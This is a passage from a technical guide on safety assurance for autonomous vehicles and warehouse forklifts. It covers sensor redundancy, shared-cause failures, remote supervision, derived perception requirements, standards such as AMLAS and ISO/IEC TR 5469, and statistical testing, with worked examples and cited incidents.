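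The laser scanner can detect people the camera misses because it doesn't have to recognise them. Robotaxi companies disagree about how much it helps to combine different kinds of sensors. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, contrast Waymo's cars, which combine cameras, lidar and radar, with Tesla's, which rely on cameras and a single learned model. They estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per car, and judge that both companies' cars performed well in Austin, Texas. But early results from a limited area are weak evidence about rare failures. Extra cameras also cannot correct a weakness in the one model that interprets all their images.

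Even different kinds of sensor can lose their independence if software merges their data before deciding whether to brake. At the warehouse, either device can trigger the brakes on its own. If a software update required both to detect a person before the brakes engaged, perhaps to reduce false alarms, the scanner would no longer protect anyone the camera missed.

### A simple checker and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs

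A complex controller plans the forklift's route and speed, and a much simpler program can check each command and override it. For example, the program could use the scanner's distance reading to the nearest object to cap the speed so that the forklift can always stop in time. Engineers can examine this short rule line by line, which they cannot do with the detector.

The rule can be correct and still fail to protect people if its input is wrong. In the self-parking car that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use as their example, the emergency brake acts when the learned object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance, so it does nothing if the detector misses a pedestrian. A checker can also fail because its design relies on a false assumption, such as that the brakes are in good condition, or because it lacks the authority to keep the machine stopped. The fleet controller's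 order to resume might override it, or somebody might switch it off, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking before the fatal crash in Tempe.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs checks for signs that the detector may be unreliable, such as an image unlike any in its training data. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the encounters in which the detector misses someone, and during 1% of the fleet's ordinary driving. Each year, it would give no warning of six misses, and its false alarms would last 1,200 hours. The warehouse could probably tolerate that many hours at reduced speed but not at a standstill, so the monitor should usually slow the forklifts rather than stop them.

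A monitor that measured only conditions such as light and fog would not react to a worker who bends down in good light. The monitor that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose also takes account of uncertainty in the model and its data. Larwood and colleagues say that AI systems routinely lack techniques for working out how uncertain their own outputs are.

### Two safeguards with a shared cause

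Suppose the scanner misses 1% of people, and its misses are independent of the camera's. The scanner then reduces the number of people struck from six a year to 0.06, which is half the limit. But suppose instead that 20% of the camera's misses share a cause with the scanner's, so the scanner is certain to miss those people too.

| Safeguards | Calculation | People struck a year |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 60 × 0.1 | 6 |
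| Camera and independent scanner | 60 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Camera and scanner, 20% shared cause | (12 + 48 × 0.01) × 0.1 | About 1.2 |

The last result is ten times the limit. It would occur if 12 of the roughly 30 camera misses at the dock involved a worker bending over a pallet, because the scanner misses those workers too.

A better scanner would hardly help. Even if it missed only 0.1% of people independently of the camera, the result would fall only from 1.25 to 1.20, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 12 shared misses. To meet the criterion with the original scanner, shared misses could make up no more than about 1% of camera misses, or one every 20 months.

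Whether a person gets clear may depend on the same circumstance. On average, one person in ten fails to get clear across all 60 misses, but a worker bending over a pallet may have his back to the forklift. If half of the 12 fail to get clear, the fleet strikes six people a year, as many as it would without a scanner.

A shared cause is hard to see in ordinary performance figures. The 12 shared misses raise the scanner's overall miss rate only from 1% to 1.02%. The forklifts' own records don't show these misses either, because neither device reported a person. Unless there is a collision, only a witness or a separate camera on the wall would reveal them.

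The assessor therefore has to search for shared causes directly. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to do this throughout the design process and to reflect the results in the safety requirements. One practical way is to take each triggering condition and each worn or broken part, and ask what it does to every layer, including the person:

| Circumstance | Camera and detector | Laser scanner | Person |
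|---|---|---|---|
| Worker bends over a pallet | Few similar training images | Pallet hides his legs | May face away |
| Low sun through the dock doors | Washed-out images | Strong light may disturb the measurement | May be dazzled |
| Wrapping film caught on the forklift | Covers the lens | Covers the scanner window | No effect |
| Worn brakes | Detection comes in time, but the forklift stops late | Same problem | Has less time to get clear |
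| Lorry engines running | No effect | No effect | Cannot hear the forklift |

The assessor should also trace the path from each sensor to the wheels and mark everything the two paths share, such as a power supply, a computer or the brakes. Faults that share an origin in design or maintenance are easier to overlook. If the designers assumed that people stand upright, that assumption could have shaped both the choice of training images and the height of the scanner. A technician who misaligns one device may also misalign the other during the same visit.

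The warehouse can then test the suspicious combinations with both devices running, for instance by placing a dummy over a pallet, and count how often both miss it. If they often do, one remedy is a second scanner at chest height. If the new scanner detected 95% of the people in the 12 shared misses, the total would fall to about 0.11 people struck a year, just inside the limit. The assessor would have to repeat the search for suspicious combinations with the new scanner, because film or low sun could make it miss people as well.

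### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these safeguards stop the forklift, which is safe only if it stops in a safe place. A stopped forklift can block a fire exit or leave a one-tonne load hanging above a walkway.

A fleet can also create a danger that no single machine would. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 put out the traffic lights, which caused Waymo's robotaxis to freeze and block other cars. *Senate Report*, an article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, adds that hundreds of them stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. It also describes a police officer in Austin who had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo car.

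One robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light causes little trouble, so someone assessing a single car could easily have approved the behaviour. At the warehouse, the equivalent might be a network failure that stops all 20 forklifts at once, three of them across the route to the exit. The assessor should look at where the whole fleet would stop. The warehouse could then mark places where a forklift may stop only if somebody is in its path, and otherwise let it move slowly past those places.

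### Outside the operating domain

The seventh stage of the SACE guidance covers the plan a machine needs for when it leaves its operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to describe what the machine might encounter outside the domain and identify which situations could be hazardous. Developers must then ensure that the machine recognises the boundary, examine every way of crossing it, choose a strategy that minimises risk outside the domain, and show that the machine carries out that strategy.

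To examine the crossings, Hawkins and colleagues distinguish four states, which might look like this for a forklift:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Driving itself | Carries pallets to the dock | Keeps driving after a child has entered the aisle |
| Under a person's control | A technician steers it round a fallen pallet | A technician steers it across the yard |

The top right state carries more risk and should be brief. A machine under a person's control should never start driving itself while it is outside its domain. That could happen if the technician left the forklift in the yard, switched it back to automatic, and the fleet controller immediately sent it a job.

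When a machine leaves its domain, the best strategy is often to return as quickly as possible. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise. A car cannot change extreme weather, so its developers need another way to reduce the risk. Sometimes a set of basic behaviours works better than a single action. For example, a satellite that loses contact can turn its solar panels to the sun and listen for commands. The usual response may also be wrong outside the domain. A drone that normally lands when it loses contact should not do so if the wind has blown it out to sea.

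Handing control to a person is another option, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that nobody may be available or the handover may fail. Continuing to drive may then be safest. They also note that the engineers who decide which risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it, and want the engineers to document and communicate the basis for their decision. For the forklifts, this means agreeing with the dock workers on a response to each excluded condition, rather than leaving the programmer to choose between stopping and creeping forward.

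### The supervisor's time

Many safety arguments include a person who will step in if the machine goes wrong. An assessor should test that person's performance as carefully as the scanner's, starting with how long the person takes to notice a danger and act on it.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) compared driving a car with supervising a partly automated one, using a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each of the 48 drivers made four trips along a city street at 30 mph. They drove once by day and once after dark. On the other two trips, also one by day and one after dark, the car steered and kept its speed while they watched the road with their hands off the wheel. Every trip included six events. In three, the driver had to avoid a collision, for example with a pedestrian who stepped out two seconds ahead of the car.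 In the other three, the pedestrian or oncoming car stopped in time.

Most people reacted before a potential hazard became an actual one when they were driving, but tended to react afterwards when they were supervising. Misplaced trust is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had told the drivers that the system could not detect hazards. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that earlier simulator studies found no major differences in how well people perceive hazards in the two modes. In one of those studies, though, performance fell more over 40 minutes of supervising than over 40 minutes of driving. A short test of an alert supervisor could therefore give too favourable a result.

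*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that people took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from an automated car. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Regaining steady steering can take longer. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds.

The warehouse has a dock supervisor who can pause the whole fleet. Suppose a forklift comes round the corner at 1 metre per second towards a worker 3 metres away. It needs 1 metre to stop, so the supervisor would have to press the button within two seconds. That is less than the average driver needed, and she is watching 20 forklifts from across the dock. The assessor should not count her as a safeguard against this kind of collision. She can still deal with slower problems, such as a visitor without a vest at the far end of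 the dock.

The supervisor also needs practice. If she has to intervene only twice a year, she may lose the skill between interventions. Hawkins and colleagues note that handovers tend to come in difficult or unusual situations. They also warn that a person who misunderstands what a machine is doing may override it when it is behaving safely. The warehouse could hold unannounced drills during ordinary shifts and record both late and needless interventions.

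### Workload and trust

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, measured what happens when one person has to help several machines. They asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Between one and four cars asked for help at the same moment, and participants had two minutes to deal with all of them. They rated their workload on a 20-point scale:

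| Simultaneous requests | Average workload |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 8.85 |
| 4 | 9.54 |

When participants received more requests, they left more of them unresolved and kept cars waiting longer. The way they gave instructions mattered almost as much as the number of cars. Their average workload was 6.06 when they chose from routes the car suggested and 9.74 when they drew the route with a mouse. An assessment of a remote worker therefore applies only to the screen and controls used in the test.

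The study probably understates some difficulties and overstates others. It had no communication delays or long, dull waits between requests. But experienced staff might cope better than novices, and the simulated cars avoided collisions by themselves.

Remote workers' workload is hard to judge from outside. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each car asked for help once an hour and each request took a minute, 50 workers would be busy at any time. At two requests an hour, the company would need 100. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars ask for help. Staffing that easily covers the average workload would still fall short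 in a blackout in which hundreds of cars ask for help together.

Tired or busy people may also start accepting whatever the machine suggests. Larwood and colleagues propose monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If the dock supervisor approves every request within a second, she is probably not looking at the picture.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote worker's answer led a robotaxi to make a dangerous mistake it had avoided until then. The following account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a probable cause.

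At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

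There was no crash. Five other vehicles, none of which the NTSB identifies as automated, also passed the bus. This happened a month after Waymo notified the regulator of a software recall over such incidents.

Seven companies, including Waymo, had assured Senator Markey that their cars would disregard dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin event casts doubt on this. Waymo said only that its system "can also reject" suggestions, which is weaker than promising that it will. A car that sends a query about whether the signals are active presumably has no firm answer of its own, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

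Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection had given the worker outdated information. Waymo reports an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds within the United States, which seems too short to matter when both the car and the bus are stationary. A poor picture might be a better explanation, though the NTSB's account does not describe what the worker saw. If a remote worker sees only what the car's cameras send, glare or a blocked view could mislead both the car and the worker, just as a single cause can make both the camera and the scanner fail at the warehouse dock.

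An assessor has to count the errors that supervision adds as well as those it prevents. Suppose the forklifts stop at the dock 2,000 times a year, and each time a remote worker has to say whether the path is clear. Somebody is in the path 300 times, and the worker wrongly answers "clear" in 1% of those 300 cases. Three times a year, a forklift that had correctly stopped would start moving towards a person. If one in ten of those people failed to get out of the way, the fleet would strike an extra 0.3 people a year, more than twice the entire limit.

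The warehouse can reduce this risk by letting the scanner keep the forklift stopped whatever the remote worker answers. It can also measure the worker's error rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the real requests, especially at busy times. This takes many scenes, because a worker who wrongly answers "clear" 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 test scenes in a row right.

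## Setting and checking requirements for the learned component

The acceptance criterion allows the fleet to strike 0.12 people a year. When neither the camera nor the scanner detects someone, one person in ten fails to get clear, so the fleet may have 1.2 such unprotected encounters a year out of 60,000. The assessor can work back from this to a limit for the camera's person detector:

allowed miss rate = 1.2 ÷ (60,000 × share of the camera's misses that the scanner misses too)

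| Scanner arrangement | Share of camera misses that the scanner misses too | Allowed miss rate | Allowed misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scanner | 1% | 0.2% | 120 |
| 20% of camera misses share a cause with the scanner's | 20.8% | About 0.01% | About 6 |
| The same, with a second scanner at chest height | 1.8% | About 0.11% | About 67 |

Since the detector misses 0.1% of people, the warehouse needs either the chest-height scanner or a detector that misses a tenth as many, and the scanner is probably easier to get. A company that sells only the detector cannot set the allowed miss rate, because the rate depends on the scanner beside the camera and on how many people walk past.

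These limits allocate the whole allowance to cases where both devices miss a person. If the assessor reserves a third of it for other causes, such as worn brakes and falling loads, the limit with the second scanner drops to 0.07%, and the detector again fails to meet it.

One limit for the whole site is also too loose. A detector that missed 0.05% of people in the aisles could miss 7.5% of people at the dock and still average 0.2% across the site. The requirement should therefore set a limit for each place and posture that matters.

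A limit on missed detections covers only the machine's perception. McDermid and colleagues analyse errors in a machine's picture of its surroundings separately from decisions that would be wrong even if that picture were perfect. The one-second braking delay in Uber's car was one of these decisions, so no requirement for the detector would have removed it.

### What perception scores count

Developers usually test a detector on labelled images. The detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a program compares these boxes with the ones people drew. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the human's box enough, for example if the overlap is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. The program uses the number of correct boxes to calculate recall and precision. Changing how confident the detector must be before it reports an object usually raises one and lowers the other.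 Average precision summarises this trade-off for one type of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these scores over all types.

The limit for the forklifts applies to encounters, but these scores are based on boxes in single images, or frames. Converting between the two requires an assumption about how errors in successive frames are related. Suppose the detector finds a person in 90% of frames, and the forklift has ten frames in which to notice someone. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. At 60,000 encounters a year, that would happen about once in 170,000 years.

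But suppose that one person in 1,000 wears a reflective coat that the detector never recognises. The detector misses that person in all ten frames, so it now misses one person in 1,000, ten million times as often as before. Recall per frame barely changes, falling from 90% to 89.91%. A developer who looked only at recall would probably attribute the difference to chance.

The scores also don't reflect when a detection occurs. Suppose a person records test images by driving a forklift towards a dummy at 2 metres per second, with a camera that takes ten images a second. The last four metres give 20 images. One detector finds the dummy in only the first ten and another in only the last ten, so both have a recall of 50%. A driverless forklift needs 3 metres to stop at this speed. With the early detector, it would stop a metre short of the dummy if it kept braking once it had started. With the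 late detector, it would start to respond only 2 metres from the dummy and hit it at 1.4 metres per second.

Recall also does not account for distance. Missing a person 30 metres down the aisle lowers it as much as missing one right in front of the forks, although the forklift will have many more chances to detect the distant person.

### Measures tied to the outcome

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, show how to derive a requirement from what the vehicle must do. Their example is a car that must recognise stop signs. They start with how many signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, which developers might base on a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on those 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road determine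 how far away it must recognise the sign. The frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames it must detect the sign in.

The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in less than 1% of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

This requirement accounts for distance, but an assessor should ask how the developer will calculate the 95%. If the test combines frames from 20 equally long approaches, a detector could miss one sign completely, find the other 19 in every frame, and pass. If the 95% applied to each approach separately, that detector would fail.

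Paterson and colleagues then translate all three requirements into one, an mAP of at least 0.90. They say that developers must justify this threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements. That will be difficult, because a detector with more misses but very few false alarms can reach the same mAP as one with fewer misses. It would be safer to test the three requirements separately and use mAP only to compare models during development. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

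For the forklifts, three measures would be closer to the outcome than any of the usual scores:

- Late or missed detections: the share of encounters in which the detector has not reported the person by the time the forklift is one stopping distance away.
- Detection delay: the time between a person becoming visible and the detector reporting them.
- Errors by condition: both of these measures, broken down by place, posture, light and clothing.

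The acceptable delay follows from the surroundings and the speed:

longest acceptable delay = (distance at which the person becomes visible − stopping distance) ÷ speed

If a person in an aisle is visible from 6 metres away, the forklift has 1.5 seconds, or 15 frames, to detect them. At the dock corner, a person is visible from 3 metres and the forklift moves at 1 metre per second, so it has two seconds. Raising the speed limit there to 2 metres per second would leave no time for detection, so no detector could be fast enough.

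False alarms need a limit too. If the detector wrongly reported a person in 1% of frames, and a single report triggered the brakes, each forklift could get a false signal to stop 360 times an hour. Waiting for three reports in a row would cut this to about one every 28 hours if the errors were independent. But a life-size poster of a person would still stop the forklift every time. Waiting would also add 0.2 seconds to the response, during which a forklift in the aisle would travel 40 centimetres.

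### Injecting errors into a simulated vehicle

Engineers can find out which perception errors matter by introducing errors and watching what the vehicle does. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this in an open-source traffic simulator. The researchers changed the information that the perception software passes to the control software without modelling the fault that might have caused the error, so the same test can work for vehicles with different sensors. For instance, an insect on a lens can make a car's software reconstruct its surroundings with a giant fly blocking the way, but it matters little to the control software whether an insect or a broken chip caused the phantom obstacle.

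In each simulation, an automated vehicle crossed an intersection without traffic lights while other traffic drove across its path. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without errors and 9,661 with one of six types of error, and recorded collisions and the smallest distance to another vehicle.

| Injected error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Missed detection | Significantly higher odds of a collision |
| Blind region | Significantly higher odds of a collision |
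| Phantom object | Significantly higher odds of a collision |
| Delayed information | Significantly higher odds of a collision |
| Angular drift in perceived positions | Significantly higher odds of a collision |
| Linear drift in perceived positions | Significantly smaller distances, but no significant increase in the odds of a collision |

Recall would reflect the missed detections but not the delays, which also led to collisions. The linear drift result is a reason to record near misses as well, because this error would have looked harmless if only collisions had been counted.

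The study covers only one kind of intersection, and the results could differ on a motorway or in a warehouse. With thousands of simulations, even a small effect can be statistically significant. Above all, the researchers chose when errors occurred, so the simulations show what an error does but not how often errors happen. The assessor has to get the error rate from tests of the actual detector.

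Simulated errors also have to persist over time in a realistic way. Nascimento and colleagues describe some earlier work that learns this pattern from production data. If engineers deleted the person from random single frames, the forklift would nearly always recover in the next frame, and the simulation would never reproduce the reflective coat case. For the warehouse, they could make the person disappear for half a second, then one second, then two, and see when the forklift stops too late. This would check the calculated limits of 1.5 and two seconds against the real control software. They could also inject a phantom person in mid-turn to see whether hard braking throws off the load.

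### From requirement to deployment

A requirement is useful only if the developer builds the model to meet it and somebody checks the result. The University of York's process for this is AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It first appeared in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. AMLAS covers the learned component, while York's SACE guidance covers the whole machine. It has six stages:

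1. Scope. Safety engineers and model developers agree on what the component must do in this machine and place, without yet choosing a type of model.
2. Requirements. They translate this into measurable performance and into robustness, meaning the range of conditions over which the performance must hold. Experts review the translation, or engineers simulate a machine whose detector meets the requirements and see whether it is safe.
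3. Data. The developer specifies, collects and checks the images.
4. Learning. The developer trains candidate models, records the reasons for each choice and tests the candidates on internal test data.
5. Verification. The selected model faces data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the machine and check that it still meets its requirements there.

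Each stage produces part of a written argument for the component's safety, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The data stage requires data that are relevant to the site, accurately labelled, balanced between types of object, and complete enough to cover the required conditions. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Completeness is harder to achieve. Paterson and colleagues list six features, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some are impossible in practice. Their hypothetical data set has too little heavy rain, so they add synthetic images.

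Adding data to fix one weakness can create another. The ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns that new training data can affect a model's existing protection against other risks. If the forklift maker adds images of bending workers, it should retest the detector on images of standing workers.

As Paterson and colleagues recommend, verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. The average miss rate on such data therefore does not estimate the miss rate on site. If half of the people in the verification images are bending, the forklifts' detector misses 2.55% of all the people in those images, compared with 0.1% across the warehouse. To estimate the rate on site, the assessor has to weight the miss rate for each condition by how often that condition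 occurs there.

Mathematical proof can supplement these tests. In an illustrative fog test, the stop-sign detector's mAP stays above 0.90 until the simulated fog reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. The developer must then show that fog on the car's roads will not exceed that level. Related methods can prove that small changes to a given image will not change the model's answer. However, Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the available methods cannot yet handle many of the large networks used in industry, and that mathematically convenient changes to an image may not occur in the real world.

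The deployment stage catches errors that arise after the model has passed its tests. A small computer on a vehicle may need a compressed version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely. This can reduce accuracy, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification tests on the hardware that will go into the vehicle. The forklift maker should do the same, and measure the detection delay there too, because a slower computer could use up part of the 1.5 seconds.

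Researchers have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, a wildfire-alert system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. These studies are some evidence that developers can follow the process, but they do not compare the safety of components developed with and without it. AMLAS deals mainly with models trained on labelled examples before use, so it fits the person detector but not a model that keeps learning in the warehouse.

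### Claims of "sufficient" quality

*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) reports an objection to how AMLAS structures its argument. AMLAS splits a claim of sufficient safety, over many steps, into smaller claims, such as that the training data are of sufficient quality and that the trained model is sufficiently correct. In a good argument, people can check the smaller claims separately, but these depend on each other. For example, whether 500 images of bending workers are enough depends on how well the model learns from them, so a reviewer cannot approve the images without knowing how the model performs.

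Kläs, Adler and colleagues raise the objection in *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases*. They propose splitting the argument early into two claims based on different rules for accepting risk. The first is that the component meets a numerical safety target, and the second is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. For the forklifts, the 0.01% limit would belong under the first claim and better training images under the second.

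Paterson and colleagues do not answer the objection directly. They describe AMLAS as iterative, so a team whose model fails can go back and improve the data. They also suggest adding arguments that the description of the system and its surroundings is good enough. Iteration helps the team find a better combination of data and model, but it doesn't establish when they can stop. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective.

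The objection seems correct, but deriving the limit from the system target removes much of the problem. If the developer sets that limit in advance and tests the model on independent verification data, the training images no longer need a separate acceptance criterion. The assessor still has to judge whether the verification data resemble conditions in the warehouse, but can do this independently of the model by comparing the data with recordings from the site.

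### Standards for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800 is the published specification for AI in road vehicles, but a forklift maker can still borrow from it. It covers models whose behaviour human knowledge does not completely define, so it would apply to a car's person detector but not to a fixed braking rule. According to Nolte and colleagues, it requires developers to trace the AI requirements back to the safety of the whole vehicle. The calculation at the start of this section is one simple way to do this for the forklifts. The specification also requires monitoring the AI's performance throughout its life, and Wolny and colleagues describe the safety case as its key deliverable.

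ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report that offers guidance for any industry but sets no binding requirements. BSI still listed the January 2024 edition as current in August 2026. The report grades the use of AI from A1, where AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, to D, where it cannot affect the safety function. Level C includes AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The forklifts' detector does not qualify for level C, because without it the scanner would miss about 600 people a year and the fleet would strike about 60 of them. The detector can trigger the brakes by itself, so it belongs in A1.

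On testing, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition states that better accuracy is "not generally enough" to ensure safety, and that a metric can hide safety problems because it reduces information. It asks four questions about the test data:

- Do they include every scenario that the risk analysis identified?
- Do they cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
- Are they large and diverse enough for each of those situations?
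- Do the results stay stable under variations that a person would regard as the same case?

The size of the test set should be based on the target failure rate and the required confidence. For the forklifts, testing against a limit of 0.01% therefore requires a much larger test set than testing against a limit of 0.2%.

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The specification still appears to be in draft. Germany's standards body listed Part 1 as a project in May 2026, and Serbia's standards institute says voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. The wording may therefore change, and a maker cannot yet claim to meet a final version.

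DIN's project page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, says the requirements will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. The forklifts' detector is an example of the first, and a simple program that caps their speed is an example of the second. DIN says Part 1 is meant to be used with the applicable functional safety standards, which for the forklifts include ISO 13849. The warehouse manager can already write the detector's miss limit, its longest acceptable delay and the conditions for both into the purchase contract.

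## Testing in simulation and on site

Testing must show whether the forklifts stay within the contract's limit on how many people the detector may miss. Hawkins and colleagues cover this testing in the eighth stage of their SACE guidance, revised in July 2026. The developer first writes a strategy explaining how the planned activities together provide enough evidence. A plan then lists each test, its required result, and the site or simulator where it will run.

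The plan must also justify the choice of tests. Hawkins and colleagues want the tests to cover every safety requirement, the features of the operating domain and combinations of those features, the operating scenarios, and edge cases, which are unlikely, hard-to-predict events that could have serious consequences.

The strategy can include mathematical proof. For example, an engineer could prove that the forklifts' speed-limiting program always leaves them room to stop. But a proof applies only to a model of the machine and its surroundings, so Hawkins and colleagues advise using proof cautiously and only alongside testing.

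### Four ways to choose tests

| Method | Example at the warehouse | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases | A dummy bends over a pallet behind the last rack while a forklift turns into the dock | Can the forklift cope with the hazardous scenarios already on the list? |
| Combinations of conditions | Dim light, a damp floor and a full load | Do conditions that are harmless separately cause harm together? |
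| Random sampling by real frequency | Encounters picked at random from recordings of the site | How often will the forklift fail in this warehouse? |
| Deliberate search for failures | A program varies a simulated worker's position and timing until the forklift hits him | Is there a failure that nobody has thought of? |

Testing every combination is rarely possible, but with ten features of three values each, 15 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. Those 15 would include dim light with a damp floor, but they might leave out the combination of dim light, a damp floor and a full load. The hazard analysis should identify the larger combinations that need their own tests.

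In a deliberate search, a program scores each simulation by how close it came to harm, for instance by the smallest distance between the forklift and the worker. It then changes the scenario to bring the next simulation closer to harm. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes searching for any failure, searching for the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

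Suppose a search runs 1,000 simulations and 400 end in a collision. The program kept returning to situations in which the forklift had already come close to hitting someone, so the result does not mean that the forklift hits 40% of people. A better search program would find more collisions for the same forklift. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that such searches tend to converge on one failure, so the 400 collisions may also have a single cause. A search that finds no collisions does not give a failure rate either, because the program may have searched in the wrong places.

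### How many trials without a failure

Random sampling can support a claim about a rate even if the detector misses nobody in the test. Suppose it misses a person with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of no misses at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

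Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The detector's miss-rate limit was 0.2% with an independent scanner and about 0.01% if a fifth of its misses share a cause with the scanner's. Supporting the first limit takes about 1,500 trials without a miss, and supporting the second takes about 30,000. At two minutes per staged trial, the first set would take about 50 hours and the second about 1,000.

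A detector can easily fail this test even if it meets the limit. The forklifts' detector misses 0.1% of people, half the looser limit, but has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 trials without a miss. A longer test can allow one miss. The bound then becomes about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so roughly 2,400 trials with at most one miss would also support the 0.2% limit.

The tester has to set the number of trials and permitted misses in advance. Otherwise the maker could repeat the test until the detector passed by luck. If the developer retrains the detector after a miss, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

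The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and representative. Suppose the tester sets up 30 scenes and drives a forklift through each 1,000 times. If the detector always responds the same way to the same scene, this amounts to 30 trials rather than 30,000, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.01%. Varying the speed slightly would not help much if the dummy wore the same coat every time.

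A test is representative if it includes situations in the same proportions as the site. If 2% of encounters happen at the dock, a representative test of 30,000 trials includes only 600 there, so even a test with no misses only bounds the dock's miss rate at 0.5%. If the dock's share of encounters then rose to 20%, the overall miss rate could reach 0.1%, ten times the limit. Ordinary operation would supply realistic encounters, but the manager needs to know whether the forklifts are safe before letting them drive among people.

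### Testing rare dangers more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weighting the results to correct for this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use it to estimate the crash rate of automated cars. In the notation used earlier for a model's failures, the estimate is:

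P(failure) ≈ (1 ÷ *n*) × sum over all *n* tests of *w*(*x*) × **1**(*x*), where *w*(*x*) = P(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

As before, **1**(*x*) is 1 if situation *x* leads to a failure and 0 otherwise, and P(*x*) is how often *x* occurs on site. The new term, *q*(*x*), is how often *x* occurs in the test.

Suppose people bending over pallets make up 1% of the forklifts' encounters, and in 2% of those the camera and scanner both miss the person. If 10,000 simulated encounters follow the real proportions, 100 involve someone bending, and both devices miss the person in only about two, though by chance the tester could easily see none or five.

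If the tester instead makes half of the simulated people bend, there are 5,000 such encounters and about 100 double misses. Each gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02:

100 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000 = 0.02%

That is 12 unprotected encounters a year, as in the earlier example of a shared cause. An estimate based on 100 failures is also much steadier than one based on two. The other 5,000 encounters each have a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98, so the estimate would nearly double if both devices missed the person in just one of them. The method therefore works well only if the tester has guessed correctly where most of the failures are.

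The estimate also depends on how accurately the tester knows the frequencies. If people bending over pallets make up 5% of encounters, their weight should be 0.1, and the correct answer is 0.1%, or 60 unprotected encounters a year, but the tester has reported 12. Running a million simulations would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 60. A situation that nobody included in the frequency model is worse, because it never comes up in the test and so adds nothing to the estimate.

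### Comparing the simulator with the real machine

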